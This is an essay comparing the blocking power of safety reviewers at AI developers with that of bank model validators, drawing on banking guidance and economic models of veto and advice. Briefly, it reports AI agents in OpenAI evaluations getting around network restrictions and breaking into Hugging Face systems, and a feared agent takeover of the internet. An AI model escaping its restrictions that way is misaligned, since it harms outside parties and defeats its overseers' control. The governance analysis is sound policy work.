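# Binding Veto or Advisory Recommendation: The Power of Safety Reviewers at AI Developers Compared with Bank Model Validators

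## Bank model validators and AI safety reviewers

A model validator is an employee or unit inside a bank that tests whether a quantitative model is sound for its intended use, independently of the people who built it. Similarly, a safety reviewer is a person or group inside an AI developer that assesses whether an AI model is safe enough to train further, use internally or release. Both work for the organisation whose models they examine, and both will sometimes conclude that colleagues should not go ahead with something they have spent months and a good deal of money on.

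The word "model" means different things in the two settings. A bank's model is usually a statistical tool built for one purpose, such as estimating how many borrowers will stop paying. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose system that can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer on its own for long stretches. The bank uses its model in its own business, while the AI developer mostly sells other people access to its model.

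### What a bank model is and how it loses money

*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) was the standard American text on the subject for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to input data to produce quantitative estimates.

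Take a bank that has lent $1 billion to people buying cars. Some of them will default, and the bank has to set money aside before it knows which ones. Accountants call this reserve the allowance for credit losses, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2021), a booklet for the government examiners who inspect banks, lists estimating it among the ordinary uses of models. A simple version multiplies three quantities:

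expected loss = probability of default × share of the debt lost after a default × amount owed

Suppose the model estimates a 2% probability of default and the bank fails to recover 40% of a defaulted loan. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $1 billion, or $8 million. If 5% of the borrowers then default, the loss is $20 million, and the bank must find $12 million that it did not set aside.

The shortfall reduces the bank's profit and, if profit runs out, its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Mispriced loans may do more damage. If the bank used the same 2% to price its loans, it charged every borrower too little interest for as long as the mistake lasted. An error in the other direction also costs the bank money, but the loss is harder to see, because the bank refuses or overcharges people who would have repaid, and they borrow elsewhere.

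The Federal Reserve and OCC define model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. They trace it to two causes. The first is a mistake in a model's data, mathematics or computer code. The developers of the car-loan model may, for instance, have taken their default rates from years when almost everyone had a job. The second is the misuse of a sound model. A manager who applies the car-loan model to restaurant loans will get precise-looking numbers that mean very little. Banks can also misuse a model without noticing, when customers or markets change but the model does not. When the guidance came out, Mark Levonian, a senior OCC official, said that banks should treat model risk like other risks by identifying its sources, estimating its size and taking steps to control it.

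### What the validator does

The validator does much of the work between a model's development and its first use. The developers hand over the model with documentation of how they built it. The validator first reviews the design, checking whether the past loans in the data resemble the loans the bank makes now and what the model leaves out. The validator then varies the inputs to see how the estimate changes. If a small rise in unemployment multiplies the predicted losses tenfold, the model is probably unstable. The validator also back-tests the model by comparing its forecasts with what borrowers did during a period that the developers did not use in building it.

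Validation continues after the bank starts using the model. In 2011 the agencies told banks to review each model at least once a year. They warned in particular about good economic times, when loss estimates can become too optimistic and the data include few bad years to correct them. In the report, the validator explains what the model cannot do and whether it needs adjustment or extra controls.

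Validation should generally be done by people who neither built the model nor use it, and who have no stake in whether it passes. The Federal Reserve and OCC regarded developers as an important source of information but not an objective one. They also noted that users tend to complain when a model hurts their results and are less likely to object when it favours them. A lending team with sales targets, for example, has little reason to query a default estimate that is too low.

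Validators are one of several groups involved in managing a bank's models. The model owner, usually in a business unit, is accountable for the model's use and performance. Control staff, usually in risk management, set and enforce limits on what business units may do. Internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works, without repeating the validation. Senior managers run it, and the board is ultimately responsible for it. Under the 2011 text, validators may challenge developers and escalate their findings, but control staff have the authority to restrict a model's use, so even a bank validator who finds a fault may lack the power to act on it.

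### Effective challenge

The agencies called the aim of all this "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis of a model by objective, informed people who can identify its limitations and get it changed. They said it depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have stronger incentives to look for faults when they are separate from the developers and when pay and company culture reward criticism. Competence is the technical knowledge and modelling skill needed for a proper analysis. Influence is the ability to make sure that somebody acts on the findings, and it comes from explicit authority, standing in the organisation and the support of senior management.

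If a validator is competent and well motivated but lacks influence, the bank can keep using a model despite an accurate memo about it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats competence, motivation and influence as jointly necessary, so a challenge has no value if any one is missing. The 2011 wording is a little looser (challenge "may fail to be effective" without influence) and does not specify how much influence is enough.

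In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued new guidance that replaced that text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the idea in slightly different words, saying that challengers need expertise, independence, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026), published in November, still describes bank validation in much the same terms.

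The force of the guidance changed more than the idea did. The agencies now say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, though they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or breaches of law. They also excluded generative AI and AI agents, which they described as new and changing quickly, so banks that use these systems must work out their own controls.

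### How a frontier AI model reaches the public

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time. To train one, a developer runs a very large computation that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text and other data well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions, carry out tasks and refuse some requests. Evaluation begins during training and continues afterwards. Staff may use the model inside the company before any customer does. The developer may release it in steps, first to a few selected customers and then to anyone who signs up. Some developers instead publish the weights for others to download, and after that they cannot withdraw the model.

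A safety reviewer examines what the model could help a malicious person do, usually with cyberattacks and biological weapons in mind. This testing can take two rounds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a promise by G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, to run in-depth tests wherever preliminary ones cannot rule out a dangerous capability. The reviewer also checks whether the model refuses harmful requests, how hard an attacker must work to get round the refusal, and how the model itself behaves, especially whether it keeps to the task and the limits that people have set for it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, one of the largest AI developers, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and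 whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Such findings are harder to weigh than a default rate, because a safety reviewer often has to judge the chance of events that have rarely or never happened, while a validator can count how many car buyers stopped paying last year. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of combining test results, usage data, incident reports and uplift studies (experiments on how much a model helps people do something harmful) into a risk assessment that can guide a decision. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that developers made at a summit in Seoul all recommend risk assessments but, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes, largely leave the method undefined. An executive who wants to proceed can therefore dispute a reviewer's finding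 in good faith, and probably more easily than a head of lending can dispute a failed back-test.

A safety check at release comes too late to prevent harm during training and testing. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident counts against the approach in Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article that compares AI companies with drug companies and would let laboratories keep experimenting but test each product thoroughly before general sale. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the incident and calls a release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions. The earlier ones include which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as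 minor, and a reviewer brought in only at release arrives after those decisions have been made.

The people involved in a release decision have different stakes in it. Safety reviewers present their findings, and research leaders speak for the model they built. Product leaders have a launch date and waiting customers, and may be under pressure to respond to a rival's announcement. The chief executive, who is overseen by the board of directors, can settle disagreements among them. The participants vary by company. At G42, for example, a governance board of four officers, including the general counsel, reviews risk assessments. Outside evaluators are a recent addition, and Amodei reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had begun working with some who are based inside the company.

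### When the reviewer says no

Suppose a reviewer reports, five days before launch, that a determined user can talk a new model out of its refusals. The company could fix the fault first, release the model to a small group, add monitoring and go ahead, or decide that the reviewer is too cautious and change nothing. Whoever chooses among these options may or may not need the reviewer's agreement to proceed with the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to say publicly who inside them can halt the training or deployment of a system, and they specify that this power must go beyond giving advice: "Not recommend stopping. Not request a delay. Not publish concerns. Stop it."

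A bank faces the same choice when a validator reports that a model underestimates defaults and the head of lending wants it in use on Monday. Banking is a natural place to look for guidance because banks and their supervisors have spent many years writing down what an internal reviewer needs in that position. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and cited as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But a validator, who works for the bank and examines its models, is a closer counterpart to a safety reviewer employed by an AI developer than a supervisor, who examines the bank for a public authority.

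Two differences between the settings affect how much a reviewer's refusal matters. The first is the outside supervisor's power. The OCC's booklet gave examiners detailed procedures for inspecting how a bank managed its models. The agencies withdrew it and the 2011 guidance in April 2026, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), but they did not stop supervising banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the supervisor's powers as a ladder that rises from questions to warnings, then orders, and finally freezing a product or blocking a dividend. A bank manager who overrules a validator has to consider that an examiner may later read the file. At most AI developers, they argue, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. They do not claim that the supervisor's powers always work. The Swiss supervisor had worried about Credit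 Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

The other difference is who bears the harm from a mistake. The Federal Reserve and OCC treat model risk as falling ultimately on the bank as a whole. A failing bank also hurts its depositors, and a bad credit model hurts the people it wrongly turns away, but the bank's own money is usually at stake, and an executive who ignores the validator risks losing it. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, its developer may lose customers or face lawsuits, but the hospital and its patients suffer first. Amodei grants that the economic damage from the Hugging Face break-in was minimal. He worries that in six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If that happened,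 most of the loss would fall on people outside the company. Managers at an AI developer therefore have less self-interested reason than a bank's managers to listen to a reviewer who cannot block anything.

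## Advice, delay, approval and veto

A policy under which a safety team "signs off" on releases can give the team very different degrees of power. The team may only advise the chief executive before a launch, or the launch may require the team's signature. Four powers cover most of this range: advice, delay, approval and veto.

An advisory recommendation is an opinion that the decision-maker is free to reject. A reviewer with the power to delay can hold a release until the developers have dealt with stated concerns, but cannot forbid it permanently. A person or committee has approval authority if the company needs their consent before it uses or releases a model. A binding veto is a refusal that the people who want the release cannot set aside. An override is a decision by someone with higher authority to go ahead against a reviewer's recommendation or refusal.

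Four questions are a better guide to which power a reviewer holds than the reviewer's job title: what happens if the reviewer stays silent, who can reverse a refusal, how long the refusal lasts, and what consequences the person who reverses it faces.

| Power | If the reviewer stays silent | Who can reverse a refusal | How long it lasts | What reversal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory recommendation | The release goes ahead | The decision-maker | Until the decision-maker decides | Little or nothing |
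| Power to delay | The release goes ahead | Only someone whom the rules name, until the developers have met the concerns | Until the developers meet the concerns or a time limit runs out | Whatever the rules demand; waiting it out costs time and repair work |
| Approval authority | The release waits | Whoever ranks above the approver, if the rules allow an appeal | Until the approver consents or a superior overrides | Anything from one email to a board vote |
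| Binding veto | The release goes ahead | Nobody who wants the release | Until the veto holder withdraws it | No price is enough under the existing rules |

If a reviewer falls ill in launch week, a launch that needs the reviewer's approval has to wait, whereas one the reviewer can only veto goes ahead because nobody has blocked it. Overwork likewise delays launches when approval is required and allows them to proceed when the reviewer has only a veto. An approver can also refuse because the evidence is thin, without having found a fault, and the people who want the release then have to provide more evidence.

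A committee has both approval authority and a veto if the company needs its consent and no executive can overrule it. But if the chief executive can sign in the approver's place, approval authority may be weaker than a firm power to delay.

Of the four powers, delay varies the most in strength. OpenAI's board has a safety committee with the power to delay. A delay can last as long as a veto if the reviewer alone judges whether the developers have addressed the concerns and may add new ones, but a hold that lapses automatically after a week is closer to advice with a waiting period.

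Even a "binding" veto may be revocable. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the assertion that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Any authority further down is a promise, which the boss keeps only while keeping it is worth more than breaking it. On that view, a chief executive who grants a safety team a veto can rewrite the policy and then launch over the team's objection. This is probably too strong as a general claim, because a contract, a company's charter or the law can give somebody else the right to make a particular decision. But the concern is fair for a veto that exists only in a policy the chief executive can amend.

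### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Shareholders have formal authority over directors, but directors may defer to executives, who often rubber-stamp their divisions' projects. This happens because a boss who knows little about the options, and whose interests are not too far from the subordinate's, does better to accept the subordinate's proposal than to guess.

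An adviser can therefore have a great deal of power. If the chief executive cannot judge a test of biological-weapons knowledge and has always followed the advice of the one person who can, that person decides in practice. An approver, by contrast, can have very little power. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors and outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept what they are given if they get involved only once the document is finished. A safety committee that receives 400 pages on Friday for a Monday launch has little more choice.

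In their analysis, a single subordinate proposes a single project, and urgency makes the boss investigate less and rubber-stamp more. At an AI developer, an executive hears from at least two sides, a product team that wants to launch and a reviewer who objects, and a hurried executive will probably choose whichever course is already scheduled. Urgency then adds to the product team's real authority.

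Real authority is hard to measure from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate and correcting the count for self-censorship. If nobody has overruled a reviewer in three years, the reviewer may be very influential, or may have stopped objecting to launches the chief executive was determined to make. They also suggest finding out whom people in the organisation court, which is less precise but possibly more informative.

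### A flag that changes nothing

An invented example shows what a company might do with good advice. A developer considers 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. The reviewer flags 80% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones, so 80 unsafe and 90 safe models are flagged, 170 in all. Releasing a safe model earns the company 10. Releasing an unsafe one costs society 100, of which the company bears 10 and other people bear 90. An unreleased model earns and costs nothing.

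Once the reviewer has flagged a model, the chance that it is unsafe rises from 10% to 47% (80 out of 170). The executive compares a 53% chance of gaining 10 with a 47% chance of losing 10:

0.53 × 10 − 0.47 × 10 ≈ 0.6

The answer is positive, so the company releases the model. It does the same with every flagged model, so the outcome for society is the same as with no reviewer. Society gains 9,000 from the 900 safe models and loses 10,000 from the 100 unsafe ones, an average of −1 per model. If the reviewer had held a veto and used it on every flag, the company would have released 810 safe models and 20 unsafe ones. Society would have gained 8,100 and lost 2,000, an average of +6.1 across all 1,000 models.

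The executive in this story understands and believes the warning. But the company would gain as much from a safe release as it would lose from an unsafe one, so it will release the model unless the chance that the model is unsafe exceeds 50%. Someone who counted the whole harm would stop at about 9% (10 divided by 110). At 47%, the company would therefore release a model that this person would hold back.

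The veto would lower the company's own average only slightly, from 8.0 to 7.9 per model, while raising society's by 7.1. A company that looks only at its accounts will still decline to grant it. The result also depends on how much of the harm the company bears. If its share of the 100 were a little over 11 instead of 10, the executive would voluntarily hold every flagged model, and advice would work as well as a veto.

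### Why a longer memo may not help

The reviewer in the example can only flag a model or pass it. A more detailed report should be more useful. Suppose that 60 of the 170 flagged models have a glaring fault, and 50 of those 60 are unsafe. The other 110 are doubtful, and 30 of them are unsafe. An executive who trusted these labels would hold the glaring cases, 83% of which are unsafe, and release the doubtful ones, 27% of which are unsafe. The company would average 8.4 per model, more than it gets by ignoring the reviewer, and society would average 3.9.

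A reviewer who counts the harm to outsiders also wants to stop the doubtful models, since 27% is three times the 9% limit. If only the label "glaring" stops a launch, the reviewer has a reason to apply it to 170 models. The executive expects this, discounts the label and goes back to releasing every model, though both would have preferred honest labels.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed what happens when an informed person sends a message to someone who then makes a decision affecting both of them. If their preferences differ, the sender in effect reports only a range within which the truth lies. Messages are more informative when the two people's preferences are closer. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare describe the limiting case, in which a sender who wants the same answer whatever the facts conveys nothing.

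A reviewer's advice to an executive can lose precision even when neither wants to release a model that they know to be dangerous. Dilmé (2018), in *Skewed Information Transmission*, studied people in roughly that position, who disagree only about how much worse it is to err in one direction than in the other. They can communicate fully if the sender observes the truth perfectly, but even slight noise in what the sender sees makes their communication significantly less precise. Safety tests are far noisier than that, and a reviewer and an executive are most likely to disagree about doubtful cases.

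A release is often a yes-or-no decision, and Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, found that advice on such decisions tends to work completely or not at all. In their model, a boss who knows only the general odds relies on an adviser who leans towards accepting projects. If the lean is slight, the boss always follows the advice, and the outcome is the same as if the adviser had decided. If the boss would otherwise reject the project and the lean passes a certain point, the boss ignores the adviser. A safety reviewer leans towards refusal, but the same logic should apply with acceptance and rejection swapped. In the example, the reviewer's limit is 9% and the executive's is 50%, and the advice fails.

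*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) studies decisions that come in degrees, such as how many customers should get a model first. It shows that a boss does better to delegate such a decision to a better-informed subordinate than to ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the boss's uncertainty. The boss accepts a slightly biased decision to avoid losing information when the subordinate gives advice. For yes-or-no decisions where the boss also has some evidence, Garfagnini and colleagues find that asking for advice is better than either delegating the decision or requiring everyone's consent.

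The problem with using these comparisons to decide who should control a release is that they measure only the boss's welfare. In the worked example, the boss is a company that loses 0.1 by granting a veto. By that test it should keep the decision, but the calculation leaves out the people who bear 90 of the 100.

### Whether power makes a reviewer look harder

So far we have assumed that the reviewer catches 80% of unsafe models under every arrangement. A constant rate is unlikely, because people work harder when their work affects the outcome. Aghion and Tirole built their theory around this point. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The boss learns the facts with probability E, and the subordinate can raise his own probability of learning them by working harder. Getting his favourite project is worth b to the subordinate.

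If the boss has formal authority and learns the facts, she chooses her own favourite, and the subordinate's work was for nothing. It counts only in the remaining cases, so his reward for each extra unit of probability is

(1 − E) × b

If she cannot overrule him, he gets his favourite whenever he knows which it is. When he does not know, he can fall back on her suggestion, which gives him on average a fraction β of b. His reward for learning more is then

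(1 − βE) × b

With E at one half and β at 0.4, the reward rises from 0.5b to 0.8b. The subordinate investigates more, and the boss, who can no longer impose her choice, investigates less. This is an argument that giving a safety reviewer a veto would improve testing, because a week spent on a difficult evaluation is easier to justify if the result will determine a decision.

In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole discuss an exception that a referee noticed. If the subordinate has an option that requires no investigation, suits him reasonably well and hurts the boss, giving him authority may make him lazier, because he can simply take that option. Their answer is that a sensible contract would rule the option out in advance or give someone a conditional veto over it. For a safety reviewer with a veto, refusing is such an option. The nearest equivalent of their remedy would be a rule that a refusal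 counts only if it cites a failed test or a missing safeguard.

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, come close to the opposite conclusion. Their adviser can hide evidence but cannot fake it, and starts out disagreeing somewhat with the decision-maker. The disagreement makes the adviser withhold some evidence, but it also gives the adviser two reasons to look for evidence. The adviser hopes to change the decision-maker's mind, and also knows that a decision-maker who is aware of the disagreement and hears nothing will suspect the adviser of hiding evidence. Giving the decision to the adviser removes both reasons, since there is nobody left to persuade.

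The worked example shows this effect if the reviewer tests every flagged model a second time, with the same error rates and independent errors. A second flag raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 47% to 88%, well above the executive's limit, so the executive holds the release. Society's average under pure advice rises from −1 to 5.3. If the reviewer has a veto, however, even a clean second test leaves about a one in six chance that the model is unsafe, which is above the 9% limit for a reviewer who cares about the whole harm. That reviewer would refuse release whatever the result, and so has no reason to run the test.

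Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the reviewer can show. Che and Kartik's argument applies when the reviewer has evidence that an executive can check, such as a transcript in which the model explains to a tester how to carry out a break-in. An executive can't check a specialist's feeling that something is off about a model's behaviour, and a reviewer who expects the executive to dismiss that feeling will not spend a month pursuing it.

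*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) provides some experimental evidence for the link between power and effort. In its experiment, one player could delegate authority to another. Players in control put in more effort than their own payoffs justified, and many subordinates put in less. This fits Aghion and Tirole's prediction about who works harder, though a laboratory game is very different from a release meeting. Players also often kept authority when giving it up would have earned them more. Dessein and Holden (2021) model leaders who enjoy making decisions and conclude that hoarding of authority is worst at the top of a hierarchy. A chief executive may therefore keep the release decision even when delegating it would be better.

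### The overcautious reviewer

The main objection to giving reviewers a veto is that anyone who has one has a reason to refuse too often. A reviewer who passes a dangerous model will be publicly shown to be wrong, while the mistake of blocking a safe one goes unnoticed because the product never launches and nobody sees that it was harmless.

In a second example, the reviewer flags 98% of unsafe models and 60% of safe ones, and an unsafe release causes society a loss of 20 instead of 100, while the company still loses 10. This reviewer flags 638 of the 1,000 models. With a veto, the company releases 360 safe models and 2 unsafe ones, and society gains an average of about 3.6 per model. If the reviewer can only advise, the executive releases the flagged models too, because each has only a 15% chance of being unsafe and releasing it brings the company an expected gain of 6.9. Society then gains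 an average of 7 per model, so the veto cuts the benefit to society by about half.

| Reviewer | Social cost of an unsafe release | Society's average with advice | Society's average with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 100 | −1 | 6.1 |
| Accurate | 20 | 7 | 7.7 |
| Overcautious | 20 | 7 | 3.6 |
| Overcautious | 100 | −1 | 3.4 |

The objection is sound when the harm is modest but fails when it is large, as the bottom row shows. The overcautious reviewer's veto breaks even at a social cost of about 55. At 100, even a reviewer who refused every model would leave society at 0, which is better than −1. The objection also applies to advice, because executives learn to ignore a reviewer who flags almost everything, even when a flag is right.

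A company can choose a middle course between pure advice and an absolute veto by letting the executive overrule the reviewer but attaching a burden to doing so, such as having to justify the decision in writing to the board. Suppose this burden is equivalent to a loss of between 0.6 and 6.9 in the example's units. The executive will then overrule the overcautious reviewer, for an expected gain of 6.9, but not the accurate one, for an expected gain of only 0.6. Aghion and Tirole call a similar arrangement contingent delegation. A subordinate decides, and the boss can take the decision back, but the burden of doing so is high enough that she does it only when a lot is at stake. They compare it to the impeachment of a president.

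The penalty for overruling a reviewer should not just waste resources. If it uses up resources such as weeks of senior staff time, and the reviewer is overcautious, a penalty above about 5.4 leaves society worse off than an absolute veto would. A penalty to the executive's reputation or bonus harms everyone else much less.

A more serious limitation is that the arrangement lets through the releases that matter most to the company, which are not always the ones worth the risk to everybody else. If the social cost returns to 100 and the reviewer is still overcautious, the executive still gains 6.9 by overruling, because the company's own stake has not changed, and so still pays the price. Society now loses about 6.9 on each flagged model that the company releases. Raising the price above 6.9 would prevent these releases, but it would stop every override and so restore the veto.

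These conclusions depend on four simplifying assumptions. First, the executive knows each reviewer's error rates, although nobody at an AI developer can know them with much confidence when the harms in question have rarely happened. Second, the company's gain is society's entire gain, so customers get no benefit beyond what they pay for. Third, no rival is about to release something equally dangerous. If one were, a refusal would prevent less harm. Fourth, the reviewer's powers do not change which models the developers submit for review.

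Economists disagree about that last assumption. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* describes a setting in which the threat of a veto makes people drop poor projects they would otherwise have carried out. If there are enough such projects, a veto works better than letting the proposers decide, however much the two sides disagree. Garfagnini and colleagues find, by contrast, that when a project needs everyone's consent, each participant can be less careful about approving it, because someone else may still refuse. Product teams at an AI developer could plausibly respond either way, by fixing a fault before the reviewer finds it or by leaving it for the reviewer to find.

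Dessein seems to offer a stronger argument against vetoes. He finds that a boss who delegates a decision but keeps a veto over it usually ends up worse off than one who delegates outright, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A decision-maker who bears a tenth of the harm and keeps all of the profit could reasonably fall under this exception. The result again concerns the boss's welfare, not outsiders'.

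The effect of blame on a reviewer depends on what a refusal does. Blocking a safe product loses its whole value, while delaying it loses only time. Suppose the overcautious reviewer can hold a flagged model for a month, at a cost of 1, and that a month of further testing shows whether the model is unsafe. With the social cost at 20, society averages 8.3, better than under advice or a veto. If the month reveals nothing and the company then releases everything, the average is 6.4, slightly worse than under advice. A power to delay is therefore a good remedy for overcaution only when the reviewer can use the time to find out whether the model is unsafe.

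## What bank supervisors say validators may block

Bank supervisors in the United States, Britain and Canada have all told banks to listen to their validators, but none of them uses the word "veto", and they mostly expect somebody else to hold the power to stop a model. A validator who finds a serious fault in a car-loan model may therefore be unable to keep the head of lending from using it.

Each country's text can be applied to the same case. The validator back-tests the model and finds that it predicted a 2% default rate for a period when 5% of borrowers defaulted. The validator reports this, but the head of lending still wants to go ahead with the model.

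### The 2011 American guidance

The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote in 2011 that validation staff should have "explicit authority to challenge developers and users and to elevate their findings". A validator could therefore tell the developers that their default rate was wrong and, if they did nothing, take the finding to more senior people. The agencies also wanted the validator's boss to have enough standing in the bank to get the fault dealt with promptly.

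Other sentences in the guidance sound much more like a veto. If validation turned up significant deficiencies, "use of the model should not be allowed" until they were resolved, or should be permitted only under very tight constraints. If the deficiencies were too severe to fix within the model's framework, the model should be rejected. People who say that bank validators can block models probably have these sentences in mind. But the agencies used the passive voice and did not say who should disallow or reject a model.

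In a later passage on roles, bank supervisors came closer to saying whether validators may block a model when they wrote that control staff "should have the authority to restrict the use of models". A validator who found that a model had failed a back-test would take the result to the control staff, who could tell the head of lending not to use the model.

At some banks this distinction may hardly matter. The agencies let banks assign risk controls to individuals, committees or both, and they listed managing the validation process among the control duties. One head of model risk could therefore supervise the validators and also approve restrictions on models. If that person blocked a model, the head of lending would see little difference from a validator's veto. Where validators work apart from the control staff, they have to persuade those staff before a model can be blocked.

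The control staff can also restrict a model without banning it. In the earlier example, the mistaken default rate left the bank $12 million short on $1 billion of loans. If the control staff let lenders use the model for only $50 million of new loans while the developers repair it, the same error would leave the bank $0.6 million short. They might also require a pessimistic default rate until the repair is done. The agencies accepted this sort of conservatism as useful, but not as an excuse to leave a model unrepaired.

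The same control staff could let a business unit depart temporarily from the usual validation procedures, for instance by using a model before the validator had finished validating it. The agencies wanted limits on that power, such as a deadline for completing the validation and restrictions on the model's use until then. They suggested that a bank list exceptions to policy in its inventory of models, and they asked internal auditors to test whether validations happened on time.

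This exception is for models whose validation has not been completed, and applying it to a model that has failed validation would be a stretch. The head of lending could ask for an exception if the validator were still working on Friday. Once the validator has reported a serious fault, the sentence about very tight constraints applies instead. The agencies dealt separately with models that a bank cannot properly validate because it has too little data. In that case, the bank should record the problem, tell users and senior managers, and find other controls to make up for the uncertainty.

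The agencies said much less about who could overrule the control staff. They expected the model's owner to make sure it had gone through "appropriate validation and approval processes", but did not say who gives the approval. They made senior managers responsible for prompt remedial action, and asked board members to keep model risk within their tolerance and to direct changes where appropriate. A chief executive could cite these duties to justify tightening a restriction, but the guidance does not forbid a chief executive from lifting one. Its passage on "overrides" is about users who disregard a model's output, such as a loan officer who lends to somebody the model would have rejected.

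### Britain's approval authority

The British text is *SS1/23* (2023), a statement by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 and applies to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The PRA grants that permission, so a British bank's capital models need the PRA's approval as well as the bank's own. The statement is about the bank's internal decision.

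Under Principle 4.1 of the statement, *Model risk management principles for banks*, validators review a model and send their recommendation on approval to a "model approval authority", which can be a committee or an individual. The bank's policies should set out this authority's role. The car-loan validator would recommend refusal, and the authority would decide.

The PRA expects whoever approves a model to make sure that the bank acts on validators' recommendations for repairing or redeveloping it. A recommendation to fix the default rate is therefore closer to an instruction than a recommendation to refuse approval, which is only advisory. The PRA sets no deadline for the repair, however, so an approver could presumably let the lenders start using the model on Monday and have the developers correct it over the following months.

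The PRA describes the validator's main job as giving an objective and unbiased opinion, and says that validators should have no stake in whether the bank approves a model. Having someone else approve the model probably helps, because a validator who had approved the car-loan model last year would have some reason to defend it at the next review. But leaving approval to someone else may also make validators work less hard on their tests, as Aghion and Tirole's theory predicts.

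Large British banks often have a third party to the decision, a model risk function that maintains the rules and controls and may be separate from the validators. The PRA observes that this function's effectiveness depends on its stature and authority, and gives as examples the authority to restrict a model's use, recommend conditional approval and grant temporary exceptions. Restricting use is a power to block, but even this function only recommends conditional approval.

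The PRA used softer words about faulty models than the American agencies had in 2011. When validation finds significant deficiencies, a bank "should consider placing restrictions" on the model, such as strict controls or a ban on using it for specific purposes. Read literally, this expectation is met if a bank considers restricting the car-loan model and decides against it. The bank would still have to document how it was managing the fault and report on it to the model's owner and users, the validators and senior managers.

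The PRA also expects banks to decide in advance which exceptions they would allow for their important models. A bank makes an exception if it uses a model that nobody has validated or that the responsible body has not approved, uses a model outside its intended purpose, or keeps using one that persistently fails its performance measures. This leaves room for a bank to use an unapproved model, which a binding veto would rule out. Exceptions should be temporary, the bank should adjust the model's output while they last, and "stakeholders and senior management" should support them.

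That last condition could be read as giving validators something close to a veto. In its next paragraph, the PRA lists a bank's key stakeholders as model owners, users, validation staff and senior management. If "stakeholders" means the same people in both places, a bank should not make an exception unless its validators support it. The PRA probably did not intend this, since the list specifies who must be told promptly about an exception, and requiring support from everyone on it would give users a veto too. The PRA had also rewritten the principle to be less prescriptive after consulting banks, as *PS6/23* explains.

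If the approver overrules a validator, the validator can still take the concern to the board or one of its committees. The PRA expects validators to have this access so that they can raise concerns quickly. It does not say that the bank must stop using the model while the board considers the matter, so the access does not give validators the power to delay a model's use. If the board next met in three weeks, the model would already be in use when the board heard the concern.

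The PRA does make it riskier to overrule a validator. It wants each bank to identify a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk and to record that responsibility in the manager's formal statement of duties, so the PRA knows whom to question if the car-loan model fails. That manager's responsibilities may include ensuring effective challenge and acting promptly when models expose the bank to more risk than its board has accepted. According to the PRA's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), the April 2026 amendments to its model-risk statement changed only a paragraph on capital-model permissions and the time that newly permitted firms have to comply.

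### Canada's reviewer and approver

Canada's supervisor is the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). Its *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers insurers and trust companies as well as banks. The guideline separates the roles of "model reviewer" and "model approver" more clearly than the other texts discussed here. The reviewer assesses the model, reports any findings and makes an overall recommendation on approval. The approver, often a model risk committee or part of senior management, has the authority to approve the model's use.

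OSFI explicitly allows an approver to accept a model with known weaknesses if the bank has measures in place to compensate for them or the "model stakeholder group" justifies using the model anyway. A justification can therefore be enough without any compensating measure. OSFI's definition of a stakeholder includes everyone involved with the model, including its developers and users, so the head of lending could help write the justification for using the car-loan model. OSFI does not require the reviewer to agree.

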